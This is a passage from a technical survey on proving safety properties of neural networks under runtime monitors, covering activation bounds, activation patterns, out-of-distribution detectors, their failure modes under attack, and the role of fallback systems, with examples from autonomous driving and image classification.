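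In the two-sensor network, the value just before the ReLU is z = x₁ − x₂. If the recorded values of z run from −0.1 to 0.1, then S is the interval [−0.1, 0.1], and ReLU(z) is at most 0.1 on S. Within the unit square, D is then exactly the diagonal strip of valid readings, because the network happens to compute the quantity that separates valid readings from invalid ones.

In larger networks, separate ranges for each neuron are often too loose for a proof. Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between each neuron's value and that of the next neuron in the layer. Such a range works like the limit on the difference between the two sensor readings. A single instruction computes all the differences in a layer, so the monitor can check these against their ranges too.

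One can also compute limits on f(x) that hold for every image in the pixel box. These limits need no monitor, but they are very loose and again allow images that no camera on a road would record.

### Why the proof covers every accepted input

If the monitor accepts x, then f(x) lies in S. The verifier has proved that h(v) satisfies the postcondition for every v in S. Since N(x) = h(f(x)), the network's output for any accepted x satisfies the postcondition.

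This conclusion holds even if the training data are unrepresentative. The data affect only where S lies, and therefore how often the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose all the recordings come from dry summer days. On a snowy road, either some activation leaves its range and the monitor raises an alarm, or all activations stay within their ranges and the proof applies.

The conclusion does depend on the implementation. The later layers in the vehicle must be the ones that the verifier analysed, including their rounding. The monitor must check the values that these layers actually receive, against the same bounds, before anything acts on the output. The early layers matter less, because the proof covers any values in S that they pass on, even if a software fault produced them. (The fault could still make the output useless.)

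### Steering advice on a motorway

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car. The network is a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. The data came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, in different weather and lanes.

One property was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels, so the researchers trained a second network, the characterizer c, to recognise it from images that people had labelled. The characterizer takes the same late-layer values as h as input and outputs 1 for a right bend. The verifier then searches S for values v where c(v) = 1 and h(v) points far to the left.

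The search found no counterexample, so the property is proved under the monitored bounds. The researchers could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but loose bounds could also be the cause. A counterexample would not easily show which explanation is right, because it would be a list of neuron values that nobody can inspect as an image.

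The theorem covers only images that the characterizer classifies as right bends. If the characterizer misses a real right bend, the proof does not cover that image, and the monitor raises no alarm as long as the activations are in range. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and claim the property only with probability 1 − γ. They also require the network to behave correctly on any training images that the characterizer misses.

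This probability is measured over all images, which can make the gap look smaller than it is. If 10% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those, γ is only 0.2%, but the proof leaves out one in fifty images with a right bend. False positives don't weaken the proof, since they only add cases to it.

For some conditions, the researchers could not train a useful characterizer. One trained to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than random guessing. A network tends to discard information that its output does not need, so its late layers may retain little about the other cars.

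*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (May 2026) still describes formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge. It defines conditions on embeddings, the vectors that a trained model computes from its observations, and combines them into rules over time, such as a rule that a robot's gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. A monitor checks these rules during operation.

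### Extending the bounds after an alarm

An alarm may only mean that the recordings were incomplete. Cheng and Yan studied how to widen the bounds without repeating the whole proof in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020). Their one-tenth-scale test vehicle followed a track using camera images of 224 by 224 pixels. They verified only the layers after the convolutional ones and set the bounds to the recorded extremes plus a buffer. When an image from the track produced values outside the bounds, they recorded the wider range for a new proof.

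The original proof includes bounds for every layer. If the wider range still produces values within the old bounds two layers later, the rest of the proof applies unchanged. In one example, two values that had ranged from −1 to 1 can now reach 1.1. The old bound on a neuron two layers later is 12. Simple interval arithmetic raises it to 12.4, which would invalidate the old proof, but an exact calculation over just those two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the proof still holds.

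On the vehicle, such checks took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. After further training of the later layers, a new proof took between 4.19% and 37.52% of it. Someone still has to decide whether the image that caused the alarm belongs to the intended use, since a successful proof does not show that.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the verification to runtime. A neural certificate is a network whose values are meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. As the system runs, a monitor computes a region containing the states that the system can reach in the near future, then verifies the certificate there by working through the neurons' on/off patterns. That region serves as the input domain, so nobody has to fix the domain in advance.

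### Boxes for each class and cluster

A single box around the activations of all classes contains a lot of empty space. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead clustered the activations of each class's correctly classified training images and fitted a box to each cluster. Their monitor accepts an image only if its activations lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class.

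They aimed to detect images of classes absent from the network's training data, and they proved nothing about the network's outputs. But a verifier could check each box in turn, as with any union of boxes.

They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on all of them. With five known digits, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 avoided false alarms, meaning alarms about ordinary inputs. Fitting the boxes to the test images as well also eliminated false alarms, which is inevitable when the same images are used for fitting and testing, but it often barely reduced the number of unknown images detected.

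The group also tried octagons, which limit the sums and differences of every pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unknown images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes over zonotopes and polyhedra, partly because of the memory needed to store the shapes and the computation needed to check membership.

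A successor, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score is either the number of monitored values outside their ranges or the total distance by which they fall outside. This lets an engineer tolerate a few small deviations. But a proof over the boxes does not cover an input that the monitor accepts with a score above zero, so the verifier would need to cover a correspondingly larger set.

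They also describe the region of input space that a box accepts. For a fully connected ReLU network, this region is a union of polytopes, with up to 2ᵏ pieces if k of the monitored ranges include zero. It can follow curved data far more closely than a box around the inputs. For image networks, their method rescales the monitored values in a way that curves the region's boundaries, which would be harder for a verifier to handle.

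### On/off patterns as specifications

A coarser description records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) stores the patterns seen in training in binary decision diagrams, a compact format for sets of on/off combinations. It can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. The diagrams are practical for up to about 200 neurons.

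Geng and colleagues turned such patterns into preconditions. For each digit in MNIST, they found the neurons that are on in at least a share δ of that digit's training images, and those that are off in at least that share. In the digit's pattern, the first group must be on, the second must be off, and all other neurons may be either. The property is that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern as that digit.

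Fixing a neuron's state makes the proof easier, because the ReLU becomes linear and the verifier no longer has to consider two cases. But these patterns involve neurons in all the hidden layers, so the verifier has to analyse the whole network.

The table shows the results for a network with 1,024 hidden neurons. The last column gives the number of wrong labels that the verifier could rule out for the digit 1 pattern.

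| δ | Test images following their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern | Wrong labels ruled out for digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 | 2 of 9, within 0.2 of one image |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 | 9 of 9, for any image |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 | 9 of 9, for any image |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 | 9 of 9, for any image |

A lower δ adds neurons to the pattern and so shrinks the region, which means the verifier's result for δ = 0.99 implies its results for 0.95 and 0.90. With δ = 0.99, the proof for the digit 1 covers 84% of that digit's test images, whereas balls around the training images covered none.

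The remaining test images would trigger an alarm if the patterns served as a monitor, which amounts to about 22% of ordinary digits. In later work, Geng and colleagues reduced this share by removing neurons that the proof does not need. Their basic method tries to drop one neuron at a time and keeps the change if Marabou still proves the property. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this left about 500 of more than 700 neurons in each pattern. Coverage of the test images rose from between 70% and 75% to between 97% and 99%. (The starting patterns did worse here than in the earlier paper.)

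Each digit took more than 700 calls to the verifier. A version that drops neurons at random took about 30 calls and covered around 93%. For the ACAS Xu region where a weak left turn is correct, the reduced pattern covered 32.43%, compared with 4.23% for verified balls. Verification is still infeasible for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the studied layers.

### Tight bounds and frequent alarms

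Tightening S gives the verifier fewer values to consider but makes ordinary inputs more likely to fall outside it. In the two-sensor network, an engineer can widen the range of z from ±0.1 to ±0.2 and still prove the postcondition N ≤ 0.2, so no valid reading triggers an alarm. But proving N ≤ 0.05 requires the range to end at 0.05, and the monitor then rejects about 24% of valid readings.

The counting bound for fitted boxes also applies to activations. If ranges for 100 neurons are fitted to 60,000 independent records, a new input from the same distribution triggers an alarm with probability at most 0.33%. Adding ranges for the 99 differences between neighbouring neurons raises this limit to 0.66%. The records must not come from the network's training data, because training may have shaped the activations for those images.

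Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers a false alarm rate of about 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. His method widens the bounds so that S contains every value each neuron can take when a training image is changed slightly, up to a chosen size of change. The monitor then provably accepts every image that close to a training image.

On a test track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unusual conditions such as darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten images per second, the average time between false alarms would rise from 16 seconds to 80 seconds. Some other monitors in the tests produced no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm. A proof over the old bounds would not cover the wider ones, so the verifier would have to run again.

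More elaborate monitors have the same problem. *TRIM* (2026) describes a learned score, based on activation statistics over several frames, for networks that locate objects in three dimensions. The false alarm rate is 24% when the threshold is set to catch half of the cases that should be flagged. Catching 95% of them raises the rate to 76%.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar activations

An unfamiliar input can produce activations inside S, because the early layers map many different inputs to the same values. If both temperature sensors break and read 5 on a scale that ends at 1, their difference is 0, so the monitor raises no alarm.

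The postcondition still holds for such an input, but the proof does not show that the output is appropriate. The broken sensors give N = 0, which satisfies N ≤ 0.1, and a proved limit on a steering angle would hold for a picture of a living room if the monitor accepted it. In the MNIST test with δ = 0.99, an image followed the pattern of a digit other than its label in 24 cases. Where the verifier has proved the property for that pattern, the proof guarantees that the network mislabels the image. Geng and colleagues note that some of these images look ambiguous to people too.

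The guarantee is weaker for a property with a learned input condition. If an unusual image shows a right bend and the characterizer fails to detect it, the network may suggest steering far to the left without the monitor raising an alarm. The estimate of γ doesn't cover this case because it comes from ordinary images.

Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they resemble the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, their basic count reached 91.8% on images clearly different from the training data but only 75.5% on similar kinds of images.

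Geng and colleagues found that every adversarial image they generated for VGG-19 fell outside the patterns. But they designed those attacks only to change the label, and an attacker who knows the pattern could try to change the label while staying within it. The patterns covered only about 40% of the training images of their classes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that rules on neuron values are opaque and give little information about the safety of the whole system. This criticism applies to the bounds themselves, since no engineer can tell whether 0.6 is a sensible limit for a neuron. It applies less to a proved postcondition, which can be something an engineer understands, such as a limit on a steering angle. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of novelty detector in parallel to catch unfamiliar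 inputs whose activations stay inside the boxes.

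## Out-of-distribution detectors as a condition on the guarantee

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how closely each input resembles the training data and rejects inputs that score too low. Developers usually add one as a precaution, but a guarantee can also be conditional on the detector accepting the input. How much the detector adds to the guarantee depends on how the set of inputs it accepts, A, relates to the claimed domain D.

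### Three ways to combine a monitor with a proof

A domain monitor, like those for the takeoff model and activation bounds, accepts exactly the inputs in D. The accepted set A therefore equals D, and the proof covers every accepted input. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes activation bounds used in this way as the assumption in an assume-guarantee proof.

An encoded detector starts from A instead. The developer chooses a detector and writes its acceptance rule into the query, which adds one condition to Albarghouthi's general form:

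> (x is in the input box) and (the detector accepts x) and (y = N(x)) ⇒ y satisfies the postcondition.

A counterexample must now be an input that the detector accepts. The box only needs to contain every input the sensors can deliver, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the proof succeeds, it covers every accepted input, no matter how badly the detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

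A separate detector has no logical connection to the proof. The verifier proves the property on D, while the detector accepts inputs that resemble the data. The developer relies on the set of accepted inputs, A, lying mostly inside D, because the proof does not cover accepted inputs outside D.

Suppose an encoded detector stores 11 readings from the two temperature sensors, (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and so on up to (1, 1). It accepts an input if both coordinates are within 0.05 of the same stored reading. A is then 11 squares along the diagonal. In each square, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.1, so 11 verifier runs prove N ≤ 0.1 for every accepted input. But the squares cover only half of the valid strip, so the detector rejects half of the valid readings if they are spread evenly. Raising the distance to 0.1 makes the detector accept every valid reading, but N can then reach 0.2 on A.

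### The arithmetic of a separate detector

The proof rules out violations inside D. An accepted input that violates the postcondition must therefore lie in A but outside D, which gives

> P(accepted and wrong) ≤ P(x in A but not in D) = P(x not in D) × P(accepted, if x is not in D).

"Wrong" means only that the output violates the postcondition. If 1% of operating inputs lie outside D and the detector accepts 20% of those, then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of operating inputs are accepted without being covered by the proof. Without the detector, that share would be 1%. The true failure rate may be much lower, because the network may handle many of these inputs correctly.

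The calculation requires the acceptance rate for inputs outside D, which can be very different from the rate for unfamiliar inputs that detector tests measure. Casadio and colleagues' small cubes around known sentences contained only 1.95% of the reworded robot questions. A detector that accepts 95% of such questions would accept at least 93% of them with no proof covering them, and it would be working as intended, because the questions are ordinary. A separate detector helps only if most of the inputs outside D are unlike the training data.

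Even then, a rate measured on chosen test sets may not hold in operation. The 20% is an average over the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test, weighted by how many of each the testers included. The mix in operation is different and may include kinds that nobody thought of. The share of inputs outside D and the fraction of them that the detector accepts can also rise together. If fog increases the share outside D to 10% and the detector accepts half of those inputs, the unproved share is 5%.

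Sometimes an engineer can estimate the unproved share directly, without estimating the two factors separately. Checking whether a generator can produce a given image may take too long during operation, but the engineer can do it afterwards for recorded inputs. The estimate is the share of recordings that lie in A but outside D. As with coverage, it holds only while conditions stay the same.

### Detector scores and their encodings

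Most detectors use one of a few kinds of score:

| Score | The detector accepts x if | Encoding for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the highest class probability is at least c | linear, with some slack |
| Distance to data | enough stored training examples are close to it | boxes or balls if one neighbour is enough, many combinations otherwise |
| Distance to class boundaries | a large change is needed to alter the predicted class | contains a search, so hard to encode |
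| Density | a generative model gives it a density of at least t | linear for flows like those of Abu Zaid and colleagues, impractical for most other models |
| Reconstruction | an autoencoder reproduces it to within ε | linear constraints on a second ReLU network |

Detectors often measure distance or density on the network's late-layer activations, because closeness in pixels says little about content.

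Confidence can be computed from the network's output alone. The softmax function turns class scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^(f_k) by the sum of all of them. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) compares two runs of the same network and approximates softmax, because piecewise linear constraints cannot express it. A confidence condition is almost unavoidable when comparing two runs, because no useful classifier is robust everywhere: two nearly identical inputs on either side of a class boundary get different labels.

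A simple approximation follows from the definition. Class k has a probability of at least c exactly when the terms e^(f_l − f_k) for all other classes l add up to at most (1 − c)/c. Each term must then be below this limit too, so

> f_k − f_l ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)) for every other class l.

For c = 0.9, the winning score must lead every other score by at least 2.2. These inequalities are linear and hold for every accepted input, so a proof that uses them covers all of A. Some rejected inputs also satisfy them. With ten classes, the other nine scores could all trail by exactly 2.2, and the winner's probability would be only 50%. The developer can exclude these inputs from the proof by having the monitor check the leads instead of the probability, so that the inequalities describe exactly the inputs it accepts. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) avoids the exponentials.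 Its networks output bits, and confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones, which a logical formula can express exactly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The usual test sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and then measures how many unfamiliar images it accepts. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, proposed a score based on how far an image's activations are from those of the other classes. They tested it with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that three detectors accepted:

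| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.43% | 51.48% | 0.04% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 51.05% | 47.47% | 0.44% |
| Textures | 61.79% | 53.63% | 19.21% |
| Places (Places365) | 56.65% | 60.76% | 35.47% |

The new detector accepts 13.79% of unfamiliar inputs on average. If 1% of operating inputs were unfamiliar and lay outside D, the unproved share would be 0.14% at this average rate, 0.35% if they all resembled Places365, and practically zero if they were all house numbers. The ranking of detectors also depends on the familiar data. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, the version in the table accepted 29.47% on average, compared with 24.07% for nearest neighbours. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method's average was 33.55%.

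How well a detector works depends on the representation as well as the score. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on image features and used its density as the score. They used ImageNet as the familiar data and set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images. With features from the encoder DINOv2, it accepted 1.83% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and 63.30% of images from ImageNet-O, which are closer to the familiar data. With features from a different encoder, MAE, it accepted 99.20% of the iNaturalist images.

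*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that tunes and compares monitors for a given network. Such comparisons need one set of unfamiliar images for tuning and another for the final measurement.

### When detection is impossible to learn

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when better training can make the acceptance rate small for every kind of unfamiliar input. The learner trains only on familiar data. Detection counts as learnable if, as the data grow, the learner comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. This must hold for any share of unfamiliar inputs, because that share can't be estimated from the training data.

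If the combinations are unrestricted, this is impossible for any detector family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting, because the two groups can overlap. For example, a handwritten letter l can be the same image as a digit 1. Accepting every image avoids mistakes on digits, and rejecting every image avoids mistakes on letters, but no detector can avoid both kinds of mistake if some images occur in both groups. Which kind is worse depends on the share of letters, which is unknown.

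Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for each input some detector in the family rejects it. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.) Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. The theorem does not apply if only finitely many inputs exist, as with digital images. But when all familiar data form one class, detection is then learnable only if the family contains almost every conceivable rule for accepting and rejecting, and no one could train such a family on images.

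*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result by showing that, without overlap, detection can be unlearnable even if the learner may choose any detector and take as many samples as the particular case requires. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

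They also found assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector can then safely accept everything within τ of a training example, and these balls cover more of the familiar inputs as examples are added. If the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size, the number of examples needed has a fixed limit. Another assumption is that the familiar inputs fill a convex set and have a continuous distribution. The detector can then accept the convex hull of the examples, but no single number of examples is enough for all such distributions.

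Under these theorems, any claim about a detector's acceptance rate on untested kinds of input depends on an assumption, such as a gap, that familiar data alone cannot confirm. The theorems do not rule out a detector that works on a particular task. A proof for an encoded detector needs no such assumption, because it covers every input the detector accepts.

### Unfamiliar images with high density

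A generative model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so density can fail as a detection score even though it seems the most principled choice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for a flow model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. Density was measured in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number gets a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejects low densities would accept practically all of the house numbers.

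The same reversal occurred with VAEs and with models that predict an image pixel by pixel. It does not occur for every pair of datasets. For example, a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the flow's determinant caused the reversal, but it also occurred in flows with a constant determinant, the kind whose density level sets can be used as preconditions.

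They explain the effect by the mean and variance of the data and the curvature of the model. A Gaussian distribution shows how variance can cause it. With 100 independent standard Gaussian variables, the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical draw, although almost no draws land near the centre. Unfamiliar data that vary less than the familiar data can fall in this central region, where the density is high but familiar data are rare.

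Newer generative models have the same problem. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gives images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to backgrounds and low-level features such as colour and texture, which dominate an image's density. When they trained the model on a classifier's features instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the higher density. An encoder can therefore fix the score, but the MAE result shows that not every encoder does.

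### Attacks and certified detectors

An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image slightly until the detector accepts it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to give low confidence to other images had an AUC of 97.6% with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. After the house-number images were changed by at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AUC fell to 3.7%.

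GOOD trains the classifier to have provably low confidence in a small box around each unfamiliar training image. It uses interval bounds on the differences between class scores to limit the confidence. For one picture of a chimpanzee, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can raise the confidence for any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes above 22.7%. For a classifier of house numbers, the guaranteed AUC was at least 97.3% against three collections of photographs, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The guarantee was almost worthless for telling handwritten letters from digits, where the AUC was 99.0% without an attack but the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

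GOOD restricts the classifier to fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds become loose in deep ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this by adding a small second network, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. With K classes, the combined prediction for class y is

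> p(y) = q · p_classifier(y) + (1 − q)/K.

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, p(y) cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes and a proof that q stays below 0.2 near an image, the confidence there is at most 0.28. Only the small network has to be verified, so the classifier can have any architecture. On CIFAR-10 the combined model was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary classifier. Its AUC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 98.3% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 53.3% under attack. The strongest attack reduced it to 54.1%, so a better verifier could have raised the guarantee by at most 0.8 percentage points.

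The calculation for a separate detector instead needs the share of altered unfamiliar images that the detector accepts at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on this share with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The 1% in the example no longer applies either, since an attacker can choose to submit only inputs outside D. Domain monitors and encoded detectors avoid both problems because the proof covers every input they accept, including an attacker's.

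Later methods extend certification to larger networks. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) average a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged confidence can rise by at most 0.8/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.1 raises it by at most 0.32. The bound holds for any classifier, but only for its averaged output. In practice the system has to estimate this average from many samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

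Certified detectors have tended to perform worse than uncertified ones. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that they could not compete with detectors trained on attacked images when changes of up to 8/255 per pixel were allowed. Some recent work still aims for resistance to attack without a certificate. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) take the median score over noisy copies of an image and reward scores that vary little between copies. This method improved the AUC under attack by up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. It also resists attacks meant to get familiar images rejected, which could force a system into its fallback mode.

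*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies the detection of altered inputs whose predicted label has changed, whatever attack produced them. The certificate depends on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. The true constant is unknown, and if a local estimate of it is too low, the guarantee fails for that input without warning.

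*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning during operation. Its certificates limit false alarms and wrong entries in the detector's memory. In the test, an attacker moved the features of unfamiliar inputs towards those of the nearest familiar ones. Both certificates held throughout, but the share of unfamiliar inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features had moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. Inputs moved three quarters of the way may hardly count as unfamiliar, but most of the loss had occurred by the quarter point.

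### What happens to rejected inputs

Once the detector rejects an input, the system needs a fallback. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention calling a person or moving to a safe state. An automated parking system can usually stop. For such a system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine measured weather, lighting and speed into a running safety estimate. This estimate also lets the system react when it leaves its operational design domain. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a second controller or a pilot who can take over in time.

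The fallback can fail too, so the bound for the whole system is

> P(system wrong) ≤ P(x in A but not in D) + P(rejected) × P(fallback wrong, if x is rejected).

If the detector in the earlier example also rejects 5% of the inputs in D, it rejects 4.95% of all inputs by mistake and 0.8% because they lie outside D, a total of 5.75%. About 86% of the rejections are false alarms. At ten images per second, the fallback would take over more than once every two seconds on average. If the fallback fails on 2% of the inputs it receives, it adds 0.115% to the unproved 0.2%, for a total of 0.315%. If it fails on 14%, the total is back to about 1%, and the detector has not improved the bound.

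A guarantee that covers every accepted input can therefore leave the system with a weaker failure bound than a guarantee that misses some. The proof covers every input that the detector with 11 stored readings accepts, but this detector rejects half of the valid inputs. With a fallback that fails 2% of the time, the system's bound is 1%, more than three times the bound with the separate detector. In the extreme case, a detector that rejects everything leaves A empty, and the fallback handles every input.

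The fallback's failure rate should be measured on inputs the detector rejects rather than on ordinary ones. For example, fog that makes a camera network's input unfamiliar also makes it harder for a person watching the same picture to take over. A fallback that uses radar would be less likely to fail at the same time as the network.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not necessarily inputs the network gets wrong. A steering network may handle its first image of a snowy road correctly, in which case rejecting the image reduces availability without preventing a mistake. Conversely, a good OOD detector should accept the ordinary temperature readings (0.6, 0.5), even though the network violates the property N ≤ 0.05 there, an error that the verifier is meant to find.

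In standard benchmarks, detecting unfamiliar inputs amounts to detecting errors. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles may be tested on an image of a house number, for which every label it can give is wrong. But when a network estimates a distance or a steering angle, an unfamiliar image can still have a correct answer, and the benchmark's acceptance rate does not measure how often the network would give it.

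Confidence and distance to class boundaries are low not only for unfamiliar images but also for familiar ones that are ambiguous, such as a 4 that could be a 9. Rejecting such an image may well prevent an error, but a test that counts only rejections of unfamiliar images as correct treats it as a false alarm. A detector based on density or distance to training data would probably accept the same image if the training set contained similar ones. A developer who wants to catch errors should therefore measure how often the detector rejects inputs that the network gets wrong, including familiar ones.
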